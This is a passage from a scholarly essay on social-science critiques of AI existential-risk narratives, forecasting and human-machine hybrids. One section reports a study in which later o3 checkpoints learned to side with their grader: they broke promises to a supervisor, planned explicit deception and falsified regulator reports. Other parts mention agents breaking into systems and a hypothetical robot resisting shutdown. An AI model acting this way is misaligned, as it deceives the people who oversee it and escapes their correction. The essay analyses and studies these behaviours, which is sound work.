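Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of this claim that concerns the public. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports their three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and others about its benefits. All then answered questions about how much various AI risks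 worried them.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them considerably more. The sample was large enough that Hoes and Gilardi would probably have detected a substantial drop. Worrying more about one risk does not seem to make people worry less about another, at least during the few minutes a survey takes.

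This is the best evidence available on the question, and it counts against the simple version of the distraction claim. It does not show what happens in a parliament or a funding agency, where time and money really are limited, or what years of coverage might do that a single set of headlines does not. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new priorities included fraud and child abuse as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so although the change looks like the displacement that Richards and colleagues feared, ministers had not replaced present harms with speculative ones. A fair test would follow budgets, staff and legislative time over several years and compare places where talk of extinction was common with places where it was rare.

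### Who gains from a warning

In October 2025, the Trump adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and he later dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture too. The theory of regulatory capture is respectable. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors.

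Sacks's charge combines a claim about danger with a claim that Anthropic would profit from rules. People can investigate the second claim by asking whom the rules would burden. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Small start-ups escape those duties, which weakens the charge. But the limits Amodei wants on China's chip supply would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, whatever his motives.

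Anthropic's profits cannot show that fear of the danger is unjustified. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. An independent tester would warn about 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones. If this tester warns about the model, the official should raise the estimate to about 31 percent (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)). Now suppose the warning comes instead from a company that gains from alarm and would issue one 90 percent of the time whether or not the model was dangerous. The official learns nothing from that warning and should leave the estimate at 10 percent.

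A company's interest in raising the alarm can make its warning worthless as evidence, but that is no reason to think the danger smaller than before. That would follow only if the company were more likely to raise the alarm about safe models than about dangerous ones. Likewise, an investor who would call a model safe whether or not it was gives officials no reason to worry less.

Many people stand to gain from reassuring the public about AI. Sacks made his career as a venture capitalist, Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that regulation might slow down, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Critics of hype compete for grants and readers too. People's interests are also poor predictors of what they say. Richards and two of his co-authors hold positions at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and they disagree with Bengio about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, another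 pioneer of deep learning, left a well-paid job at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

Critics often cite Foucault when they want to expose an expert's interests, but in *Truth and Power* he says it would be a dangerous error to discount specialists because they serve the state or capital. He has in mind people such as the atomic scientists, whose particular knowledge let them speak about the fate of the world. He grants that such specialists often do serve the state or capital, but says this shows how strategic their position is. On his view, a nuclear physicist on a government salary is somebody to question closely, and the same should hold for an AI researcher with shares in the company.

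The history of the ozone layer shows that a warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of the refrigerant gases called CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits on them. Some people suspected that it hoped to sell more expensive substitutes, and it did go on to sell them. But the evidence against CFCs did not depend on DuPont's motives. British scientists had already measured a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and research flights in 1987 tied the loss to chlorine from CFCs.

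## Situated knowledge and the forecasting of catastrophe

Forecasts reflect people's interests, but also their training, instruments and workplaces, which affect what they notice and what they never think to check. Donna Haraway's argument about situated knowledge covers these less deliberate influences, so it applies to honest forecasters as much as to self-serving ones.

### Seeing from somewhere

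Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, began by criticising fellow feminists for how they had used strong social constructivism to challenge biased science. If every scientific claim was just a move in a contest for power, she argued, so was every feminist claim, and feminists had one more excuse not to learn modern physics. She wanted to keep the idea that all knowledge has a history without giving up on "faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

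Donna Haraway's "Situated Knowledges" criticises the "god trick", the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere". One of its examples is magazine photographs of the outer planets. A space probe sent back digital signals, which people reassembled and coloured, but readers feel that they are simply looking at another world. The pictures show what one instrument could record from one place. That doesn't make them false, but a reader who knows it can ask what the instrument would have missed.

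Haraway objected just as strongly to relativism, which she called "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Relativists who treat all views as equally good never have to examine any of them or defend their own.

Donna Haraway concluded that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". Everybody observes from some position, with some equipment. People who admit what theirs is are much easier to correct than people who claim to have no position, because others can work out what they have missed and hold them answerable for it. A community that connects several limited views can therefore get a better account than any one member could, but only if the members do not all make the same mistake.

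Haraway also prefers the views of people with little power because she thinks they have a decent chance of seeing through the god trick, though she warns against romanticising them. This raises what the philosopher Louise Antony calls the bias paradox. If every view is partial, it is hard to say why partiality is a fault in some views and a virtue in others. Haraway needs a test other than position, and the obvious one is how well a view stands up to evidence.

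Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, makes a more practical proposal called "strong objectivity". Ordinary scientific methods can catch one researcher's prejudice, because colleagues do not share it, but these methods are bad at catching assumptions that the whole community shares. Harding therefore recommends starting research from the lives of people outside the dominant group, who raise questions that nobody inside has thought of, though the answers may lie elsewhere. She considers this starting point necessary but not sufficient for the greatest objectivity. "Necessary" seems too strong, since communities sometimes discover their own shared mistakes, though it can take years.

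### The three-week ban

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. Scientists and political leaders at first said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and other upland areas, and said the ban would last three weeks. The Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* put the number of restricted farms at around 9,800, with more than four million sheep. The last controls ended on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years later.

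Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three weeks came from. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. The limit was 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, and in May the ministry had found Cumbrian lamb at 1,500. A lamb at that level would fall to the limit in a week, and even one that started at nearly 3,400 would do so in three.

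The arithmetic is correct if the lamb stops eating caesium. The scientists believed this would happen because, in the lowland clay soils they had studied, caesium binds to the clay and grass cannot take it up. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. The grass kept absorbing it, so the lambs took in more caesium as they got rid of the old.

Brian Wynne (1992), in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, reported interviews with the Cumbrian hill farmers, who knew much that the scientists did not. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys, but the farmers knew that this grass was scarce and that a full flock would reduce it "to a desert in days". One official mentioned straw as feed, and a farmer told Wynne he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it.

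The scientists also wanted to try bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. They spread different amounts on fenced plots of hillside and tested the sheep in each. The farmers warned them that hill sheep are used to roaming open land and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

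None of this knowledge would have corrected the forecast. The farmers did not know how caesium behaves in peat, and Wynne reports no prediction from them of how long the contamination would last. Some ecologists told him afterwards that they had known, and had warned the government, but that official advisers thought too much like physicists to listen. Wynne treated who had known what as unsettled. If the ecologists were right, the ministry was ignoring two groups it needed, the farmers for their knowledge of grazing and the ecologists for their knowledge of soil. The case supports seeking out people with relevant experience, whether or not they have certificates, but it gives little support to weighting everyone's opinion equally.

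The mistake had cost the government over £8 million in compensation alone by April 1991, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. The loss of trust was worse. Farmers who followed advice to keep their lambs lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period. Many accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to get rid of hill farming. Wynne found that the scientists' certainty caused much of this mistrust. The farmers lived with uncertainty every year and would have respected an admission of ignorance, but the scientists never even admitted making a serious mistake. Farmers did come to trust the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a local research centre whose staff spoke plainly about what they did not know, but Nisbet reports that they never stopped mistrusting central government.

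That mistrust extended to the question of where the caesium had come from. The contamination lasted longest in a crescent of hills near Sellafield, a nuclear site where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and the authorities had kept much of the story secret. Many farmers suspected that Sellafield was the source. Scientists replied that Chernobyl's fallout could be distinguished by its ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which was about two to one, compared with about ten to one for caesium from Sellafield. They later conceded that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl and the rest was from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

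The farmers were partly right, though not because they lived near Sellafield. Living there led them to ask for measurements of the high fells from before 1986, which would have largely settled the matter, but the ministry sent them figures for the coast instead.

The 26 years of restrictions on sheep also make the scientists look worse than they were, because officials kept the 1986 limit for decades without asking whether it still made sense. When officials later calculated the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of this lamb, the highest figure was 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1 millisievert. The early reassurances about health may have been roughly correct, even though the forecast about sheep was badly wrong.

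### Where AI forecasts come from

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the people who forecast disaster from AI, much as Wynne had studied the ministry's scientists. They describe these forecasters as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The community grew out of overlapping circles interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). Its members sustained it through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

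Their introduction describes an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, gets a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums as before. The student would meet the same assumptions at every career stage, the situation that worried Harding.

The FTX Future Fund's prizes show that the community was open to some criticism. In September 2022 the fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to change its estimates about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control at 15 percent, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. But entrants had to argue about the fund's probabilities, so anyone who thought the question was badly framed had little hope of winning. FTX went bankrupt that November,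 before the fund had awarded any of the prizes.

The community has since spread through companies, universities and governments, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that current forecasting draws heavily on a small set of methods and disciplines. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, the community's researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

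Independent checking may be one of those strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment and found none that cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine seriously discussed their limitations. Ten papers read by one person is a tiny sample, but it suggests that these researchers, unlike the ministry, readily admit uncertainty but lack anyone else to check their work.

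In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos studies an earlier period with the method Pinch and Bijker used on bicycles. Between 2014 and 2018, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios and influenced policy debates, despite having little or no knowledge of AI programming. Many researchers in symbolic AI, the older tradition of giving computers explicit rules, criticised such warnings. They remembered the "AI winters", when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much, so their scepticism was also shaped by their position.

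Hawking's best-known article on the subject, from May 2014, complicates this account. One of his three co-authors was Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, but the newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline. Galanos is right that prestige decided who got the attention, but the warnings also had expert support. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop neural networks, began to make them in 2023, so critics can no longer dismiss them as the worries of people without that experience.

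### Asking more experts

An obvious remedy for relying on a narrow group of forecasters is to survey a larger one. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and gave differently worded questions to randomly chosen groups. In one group, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10 percent. These answers are inconsistent, because the second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause that outcome.

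Wording affected the dates even more. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close because an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks.

Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on who is asked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts on various risks and for "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. One question was how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median AI expert said 12 percent and the median superforecaster about 2 percent. Among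 the experts on all risks, 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on at least one question that has since been settled. They expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from two companies reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. A critic who concluded that the movement had inflated the experts' estimates might expect the superforecasters' distance from the field to make them more accurate. It did not on this question, though one school mathematics contest is very weak evidence about extinction.

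In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21 percent of 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as preventing people from switching them off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. Perhaps reading more would make them worry more, or perhaps hardly anyone reads this literature unless they are already worried.

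### Why people trust a percentage

People readily quote these numbers even though the estimates vary so much depending on the question and the people present. The historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that professionals turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders do not trust their judgement.

Porter, who called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", compared engineers in two countries. Nineteenth-century French state engineers came from elite schools and had secure positions. They calculated a great deal, but they could defend a decision about a canal or railway as a matter of expert judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences, faced suspicious politicians, hostile railways and electricity companies, and rival agencies. Under this pressure it developed strict rules for weighing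 costs against benefits, so that its critics could check its sums.

AI forecasters fit this pattern well. Many of the early ones had no university post or laboratory, and they were writing about an event without precedent. Newspapers would print Hawking's worries without a figure attached, while an unknown forecaster could offer a percentage and set out the reasoning for strangers to attack. If Porter is right, forecasters first used percentages because their authority was weak, though the percentages may have given them authority since.

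But the Corps' rules were public and applied to every project, so an opponent could catch the Corps bending them. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe share no such rules, and nobody can score their estimates soon enough to be useful. An estimate of 10 percent may look like a figure from the Corps' accounts, but it lacks the shared, public rules that made those accounts worth trusting.

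### What a position can tell an analyst

Sceptics can fairly object that a forecaster's position has no bearing on whether the forecast is true. Caesium's movement through peat does not depend on who studies it, and judging a claim by its origins is a familiar fallacy. Haraway's argument survives this objection if analysts use a forecaster's position only to decide where to look for missing evidence. Somebody who knew in June 1986 that the ministry's model came from clay soils could have asked for measurements of grass on peat. Only those measurements could have tested the forecast, which might well have been right if the peat had retained the caesium.

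The same approach works for AI, and the answers can raise or lower a risk estimate. A forecaster with a computing background may expect AI to help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A laboratory technician might know of a step that keeps failing for reasons no manual mentions, which would lower the estimate. The forecaster may also assume that a hospital could simply disconnect a misbehaving AI system. The hospital's computer staff might explain why it couldn't, which would raise the estimate.

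Differences in values seem to explain less of the disagreement about AI risk than one might expect. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many AI researchers and executives have appeared. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ over how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, and evidence could in principle help resolve both questions. Harding would point out that guests on one podcast may share assumptions that none of them has reason to mention.

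Engineers who build AI systems also see them from a particular position, which is the best one available for some questions. They work with models before the public sees them, and they can read the records of what the systems did. Like the hill farmers who handled sheep every day, they learn from direct experience. MacKenzie found in his study of missiles that the people who worked on guidance systems knew too much about the flaws to be fully confident, while officials who were committed to the missiles but did not work on them had far fewer doubts. He called this dip in doubt the "certainty trough". A minister who hears a single percentage from an adviser is probably in a similar position to those officials.

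People close to a technology have their own blind spots, though. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He knew a great deal about image recognition but much less about the rest of a radiologist's job, and almost a decade later American hospitals were still short of radiologists.

Engineers can even misjudge their own work. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. Afterwards the programmers thought the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with them. The tools have improved so much since then that the experiment is a poor guide to what they can do now. It is still good evidence that people who use a system all day can be wrong about its effect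 on them when nobody has measured it.

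## Hybrids of humans and machines

Some critics of runaway-technology stories argue that the idea of a machine takeover is confused because no clear line separates humans from machines. A takeover needs one party to lose power and another to gain it, but machines run only because people build, power and repair them, and people now do much of their thinking and working through machines. Programming with AI tools is an example of this mixing. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, rewrites half of it and builds on the rest, it is hard to say who wrote the result. The programmers in METR's experiment could not tell how much their AI tools were helping them.

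### The cyborg

The best-known picture of humans mixing with machines comes from Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1991), first published in 1985. She meant the cyborg partly as a fact, since modern medicine is full of hybrids of machine and organism, and partly as what she called an ironic political myth. According to The Yale Review's *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* (2026), American feminists of the time tended to see technology as a tool of male power and often felt closer to nature. Haraway, however, thought there was no pure nature to go back to.

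"A Cyborg Manifesto", by Donna Haraway, argues that people could easily tell older machines from living things because those machines did not move or design themselves. By the 1980s, biologists were describing organisms as codes and computers seemed "disturbingly lively", so it was no longer clear "who makes and who is made". Haraway concluded that the machine "is us, our processes", and that machines "do not dominate or threaten us". In her view, taking responsibility for technology therefore means refusing "a demonology of technology". Someone who thinks of AI as a demon sees it as an outside force and has no reason to ask who owns it.

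Haraway wrote that a cyborg world might mean the final imposition of a grid of control on the planet, or might mean people living without fear of their kinship with animals and machines. She wanted readers to keep both possibilities in view, not to feel reassured. Her claim that machines do not threaten us is the weak point, because she gives no reason why something that is part of us could not also be a danger to us.

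Haraway wanted people to enjoy confusing the boundary between human and machine, but the Yale Review's essay argues that this boundary is practically invisible in chatbots, which suits the companies that sell them. The chatbot seems to work by itself, and customers do not see the contract workers who label its training data, some for two dollars an hour.

### Agency in the operating theatre

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked for many years at Xerox's research centre in California, has studied this kind of hidden work closely. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she uses "agency" in its simplest sense, the capacity for action. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she argues that this capacity comes from arrangements of people and things, not from inside an individual, as people usually assume.

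One of her examples is Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia. As a patient loses consciousness, the job of keeping them alive passes step by step from their own body to an arrangement of anaesthetists, machines and routines, and afterwards it passes back. The patient still affects what happens, because the anaesthetist constantly reads signs from the body. Another is Margun Aanestad's study of keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon watches a video screen instead of looking into a large incision. Each change in the equipment forces other changes. Operating theatre staff, most of them women, work these out on the spot, though hardly anyone thinks of them as designers.

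Suchman says that people draw the line between humans and machines in practice, for particular purposes, and could draw it elsewhere. She does not say that the two are the same. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* therefore focuses on how people come to treat humans and machines as similar or different, and with what consequences, rather than on the status of humanlike machines. *Autonomous systems and their attachments*, a conference panel proposal from 4S, an international society for STS scholars, similarly suggests studying what an AI system is attached to instead of how autonomous it is. One of its questions is how the world might need to change to accommodate robots.

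Anyone worried about AI can use this idea to ask which capacities an organisation has moved into its software, and whether anyone could move them back. Anaesthetists plan from the start for the patient to breathe unaided again. A company that replaces its accounts department with AI agents may have no such plan, and after a few years it may have nobody left who could do the accounts.

### Who gave the robot the knife?

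Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety* (2017), apply the hybrid view to takeover stories. They distinguish an AI program from an AI system. A program is lines of code and does nothing in the world by itself. A system is the code together with its setting, including the people who install it, maintain it and treat its output as meaningful. A trading program, for example, is only one part of a stock exchange.

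Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the habit of overlooking the people involved when considering a program. They find it in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where an AI secretly prepares a strike against humanity. They compare this to imagining that trading bots take over the world's stock exchange and keep trading when nobody is interested in money and no companies stand behind the shares.

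They also think the word "autonomy" misleads people. Human autonomy is the capacity to decide, choose and act, which people connect with freedom and moral responsibility. A computer may be autonomous only in the sense that it acts on data its programmer did not specify, or that it moves around an apartment by itself, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Someone who hears the word used in the computing sense may understand it in the human sense and imagine a machine with interests of its own. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), the same two authors blame AI researchers as well as the public for this confusion. Researchers and engineers do seem divided. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed news and social media and interviewed 57 AI professionals for *Method, Mind, and Morality*, which describes a continuing debate over whether AI is a passive tool or something closer to a mind.

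Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is a chess-playing robot imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The robot kills anyone who tries to unplug it and robs banks to pay for chess books. Johnson and Verdicchio object that "drive" and "self-protection" are metaphors when applied to a computer, and that Omohundro treats them as real. They also ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?", since a robot that could stab someone would need an arm, sensors and suitable software.

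This was a fair question about a chess robot, but it is less reassuring about AI agents. Developers now give agents general-purpose tools, such as a command line and an internet connection, because agents need them for ordinary work. The same tools let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. Omohundro's argument also doesn't require human-like feelings, since a program can't win once it is unplugged.

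The stock exchange comparison counts against stories in which machines kill everyone and carry on alone, at least until robots can run power stations and chip factories. It is much weaker evidence that people would stay in charge. An embezzler needs the bank's staff, computers and customers as much as an honest clerk does, and machines could likewise depend on people without being under their control.

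Johnson and Verdicchio concede that AI with badly set limits can escape human control, and that switching it off will be more disruptive as people come to depend on it. They think anxiety about AI is justified but should be directed at the people who fund, design and test the systems. Their advice is to "follow the humans". They call the alarmists' scenarios unrealistic, but they show only that these scenarios are incomplete and lead people to fear the wrong thing.

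### Blaming the nearest person

People who follow this advice may stop at the first human they find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

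Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed this, and the operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full and decided there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

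Newspapers blamed human error. The president's commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made things worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money, and the control room's designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

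Her most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in March 2018. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had assigned one person to watch a system in which she rarely had to intervene.

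Elish's idea can be applied before an accident as well as after one. Suppose a company says that a human approves everything its AI agents do, and this person has to approve 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day. With about 14 seconds for each action, the approver's real role is to take the blame when something goes wrong.

This is the most practical result of the hybrid view, but it works only if the analyst can still distinguish the parts of the hybrid. Elish can say that people blamed the wrong person only because she can work out how much control each person had. An analyst who can do this for operators and managers can also ask what the software contributed.

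### A model that sided with its grader

One part of a hybrid of people and machines might work against the rest, just as a tumour can kill the body it is part of. A recent experiment measured how a tendency of this kind grew in an AI model.

AI companies train many of their models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

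Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, started with four versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. For each comparison, they made two copies of a version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. These preferences were reversed in the other copy's documents. The researchers chose trivial points of style so that neither answer would be better. They used training documents because a model might disbelieve a prompt stating the grader's preference,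 or recognise it as a test.

They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated a gap:

gap = (how often the first copy used double quotation marks) − (how often the second copy did)

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader's preference, minus 100 for one that always followed the users', and zero if neither preference made any difference.

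The researchers repeated this with other points of style, and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law in place of the users. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps changed comparatively little when the researchers set the other parties against one another, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

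*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, gives the figures for a more serious choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
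|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version described its plan as explicit deception in its written reasoning and then carried it out. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

To check the method, the researchers also trained other models to please one known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it did less well with the model they had trained to please users.

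This is good evidence that the tendency grew during this training run, but weaker evidence about AI in general. It comes from one run of one model on mostly short tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain in some of the coding tests. The versions also had no safety training, so they differed from the o3 that customers used.

### Making something and controlling it

The human role in this case is easy to trace. OpenAI's staff chose the tasks and the grader and decided how long to train, but nothing suggests that any of them wanted a model that would break a promise to score well with a grader. Højmark and colleagues describe the tendency as a side effect that training can introduce, so people produced it without choosing it.

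Johnson and Verdicchio are right that human decisions lie behind whatever an AI system does, but this is a claim about the system's history. People have made a system if their decisions brought it about. They can do that without controlling it, because control requires that they can find out what the system is doing and change it when they want to.

Haraway's own life is an example. She writes that she, an Irish Catholic girl, could take a doctorate in biology because the Soviet satellite Sputnik had frightened the United States into paying for science education. The policy was meant to produce loyal technocrats, but it also produced many dissidents, including her. She hoped that cyborgs would turn out the same way. She wrote that they were the offspring of militarism and capitalism, but that such offspring are often "exceedingly unfaithful to their origins". That unfaithfulness is welcome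 to someone who dislikes militarism and capitalism, but less so to a developer whose model departs from its instructions.

OpenAI had not lost control of these versions of o3, since its researchers could test and delete them. But the usual correction, penalising broken promises, may not work well, because the model may learn only that this particular grader rewards honesty. The late version broke its promise just 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so a model like it could do well on an honesty test and still lie when it predicted that the grader would reward a lie. Højmark and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their experiment did not test whether further training would remove the tendency.

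### What STS scholars can reply

Many STS scholars never thought machines were passive. Bruno Latour, the French scholar most closely associated with actor-network theory, wrote in 1992 about a mechanical door-closer so stiff that it kept out small children and frail old people. He counted it as an actor because it made a difference to what people did. Suchman notes that actor-network theorists call for a "generalized symmetry" between people and things. She also takes from the physicist Karen Barad the idea that materials "kick back" when people work with them. She had been writing about the agency of machines since the 1980s and returned to the subject in *Human/Machine Reconsidered* (1998). She and Latour both deny that a machine or a person has the capacity to act all by itself.

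The experiment partly supports the social-constructivist critics. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situation, so a model might do it when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. The model also acted to satisfy a grader that people had made, against what other people wanted, so the conflict was not between machines and humanity.

But anyone who replies this way can no longer argue that takeover stories are confused. If the parts of a hybrid can act against one another, one part can take over by gaining power at the expense of the others, even if they are too closely joined to count as separate parties.

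Part of the remaining dispute is about words. Johnson and Verdicchio might object that a computer does not "believe" anything about its grader. Højmark and colleagues measure belief by its effect on the model's behavior, and the difference between 87 percent and 9 percent does not depend on what its cause is called.

Generalized symmetry, the rule that humans and nonhumans should be described in the same terms, has a more serious problem. The rule is good for noticing things like door-closers, which sociologists had mostly ignored. But a door-closer does not adjust how hard it pushes to suit what it expects an inspector to reward, as an AI model might. Someone deciding whether to connect a model to a power grid needs to know which actors will behave differently when nobody is checking, and the rule doesn't help with that.

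Scholars can still disagree about whether the tendency belongs to the model or to the arrangement around it. The early and late versions of o3 learned from the same documents and faced the same tests, so the difference between them must come from the models themselves. Anyone who copied the late version's file would probably copy the tendency too. Suchman could answer that a laboratory test is also an arrangement, and that the same model might behave differently in a hospital or a bank. Researchers could test this by using one version in many settings. If the tendency varied with the setting, an inspector would learn most by examining the hospital or the bank, but if it persisted everywhere, the inspector should start with the model.

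## Loss of control as an organisational failure

Sociologists who study accidents usually start with the organisation involved, such as a hospital or a bank. They look for causes in how it divides work, passes on information and rewards staff, as well as in whatever broke. They have found that people can lose control of a machine even when every part works as designed.

### Two conditions for a normal accident

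The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island soon after the meltdown and thought it was wrong to blame the operators. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that such accidents are bound to happen now and then in any system that meets two conditions.

One condition is complex interaction, in which parts of the system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The tank that misled the operators at Three Mile Island is an example. The other is tight coupling, in which each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone has worked out what it is. A nuclear plant meets both conditions. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetabling error can wait a few days to be fixed, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

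Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make a system less safe by adding parts that could interact. He also thought that operators need freedom to improvise when they face a surprise, but strict orders from above when a process leaves no time for discussion, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents is hard to test because he did not say how often such accidents should occur, and because any system looks more complex once investigators have examined it in detail. The theory works better as a guide to what to look for.

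### How NASA learned to live with a bad seal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger disaster, which took years to develop. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape from a booster rocket. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals.

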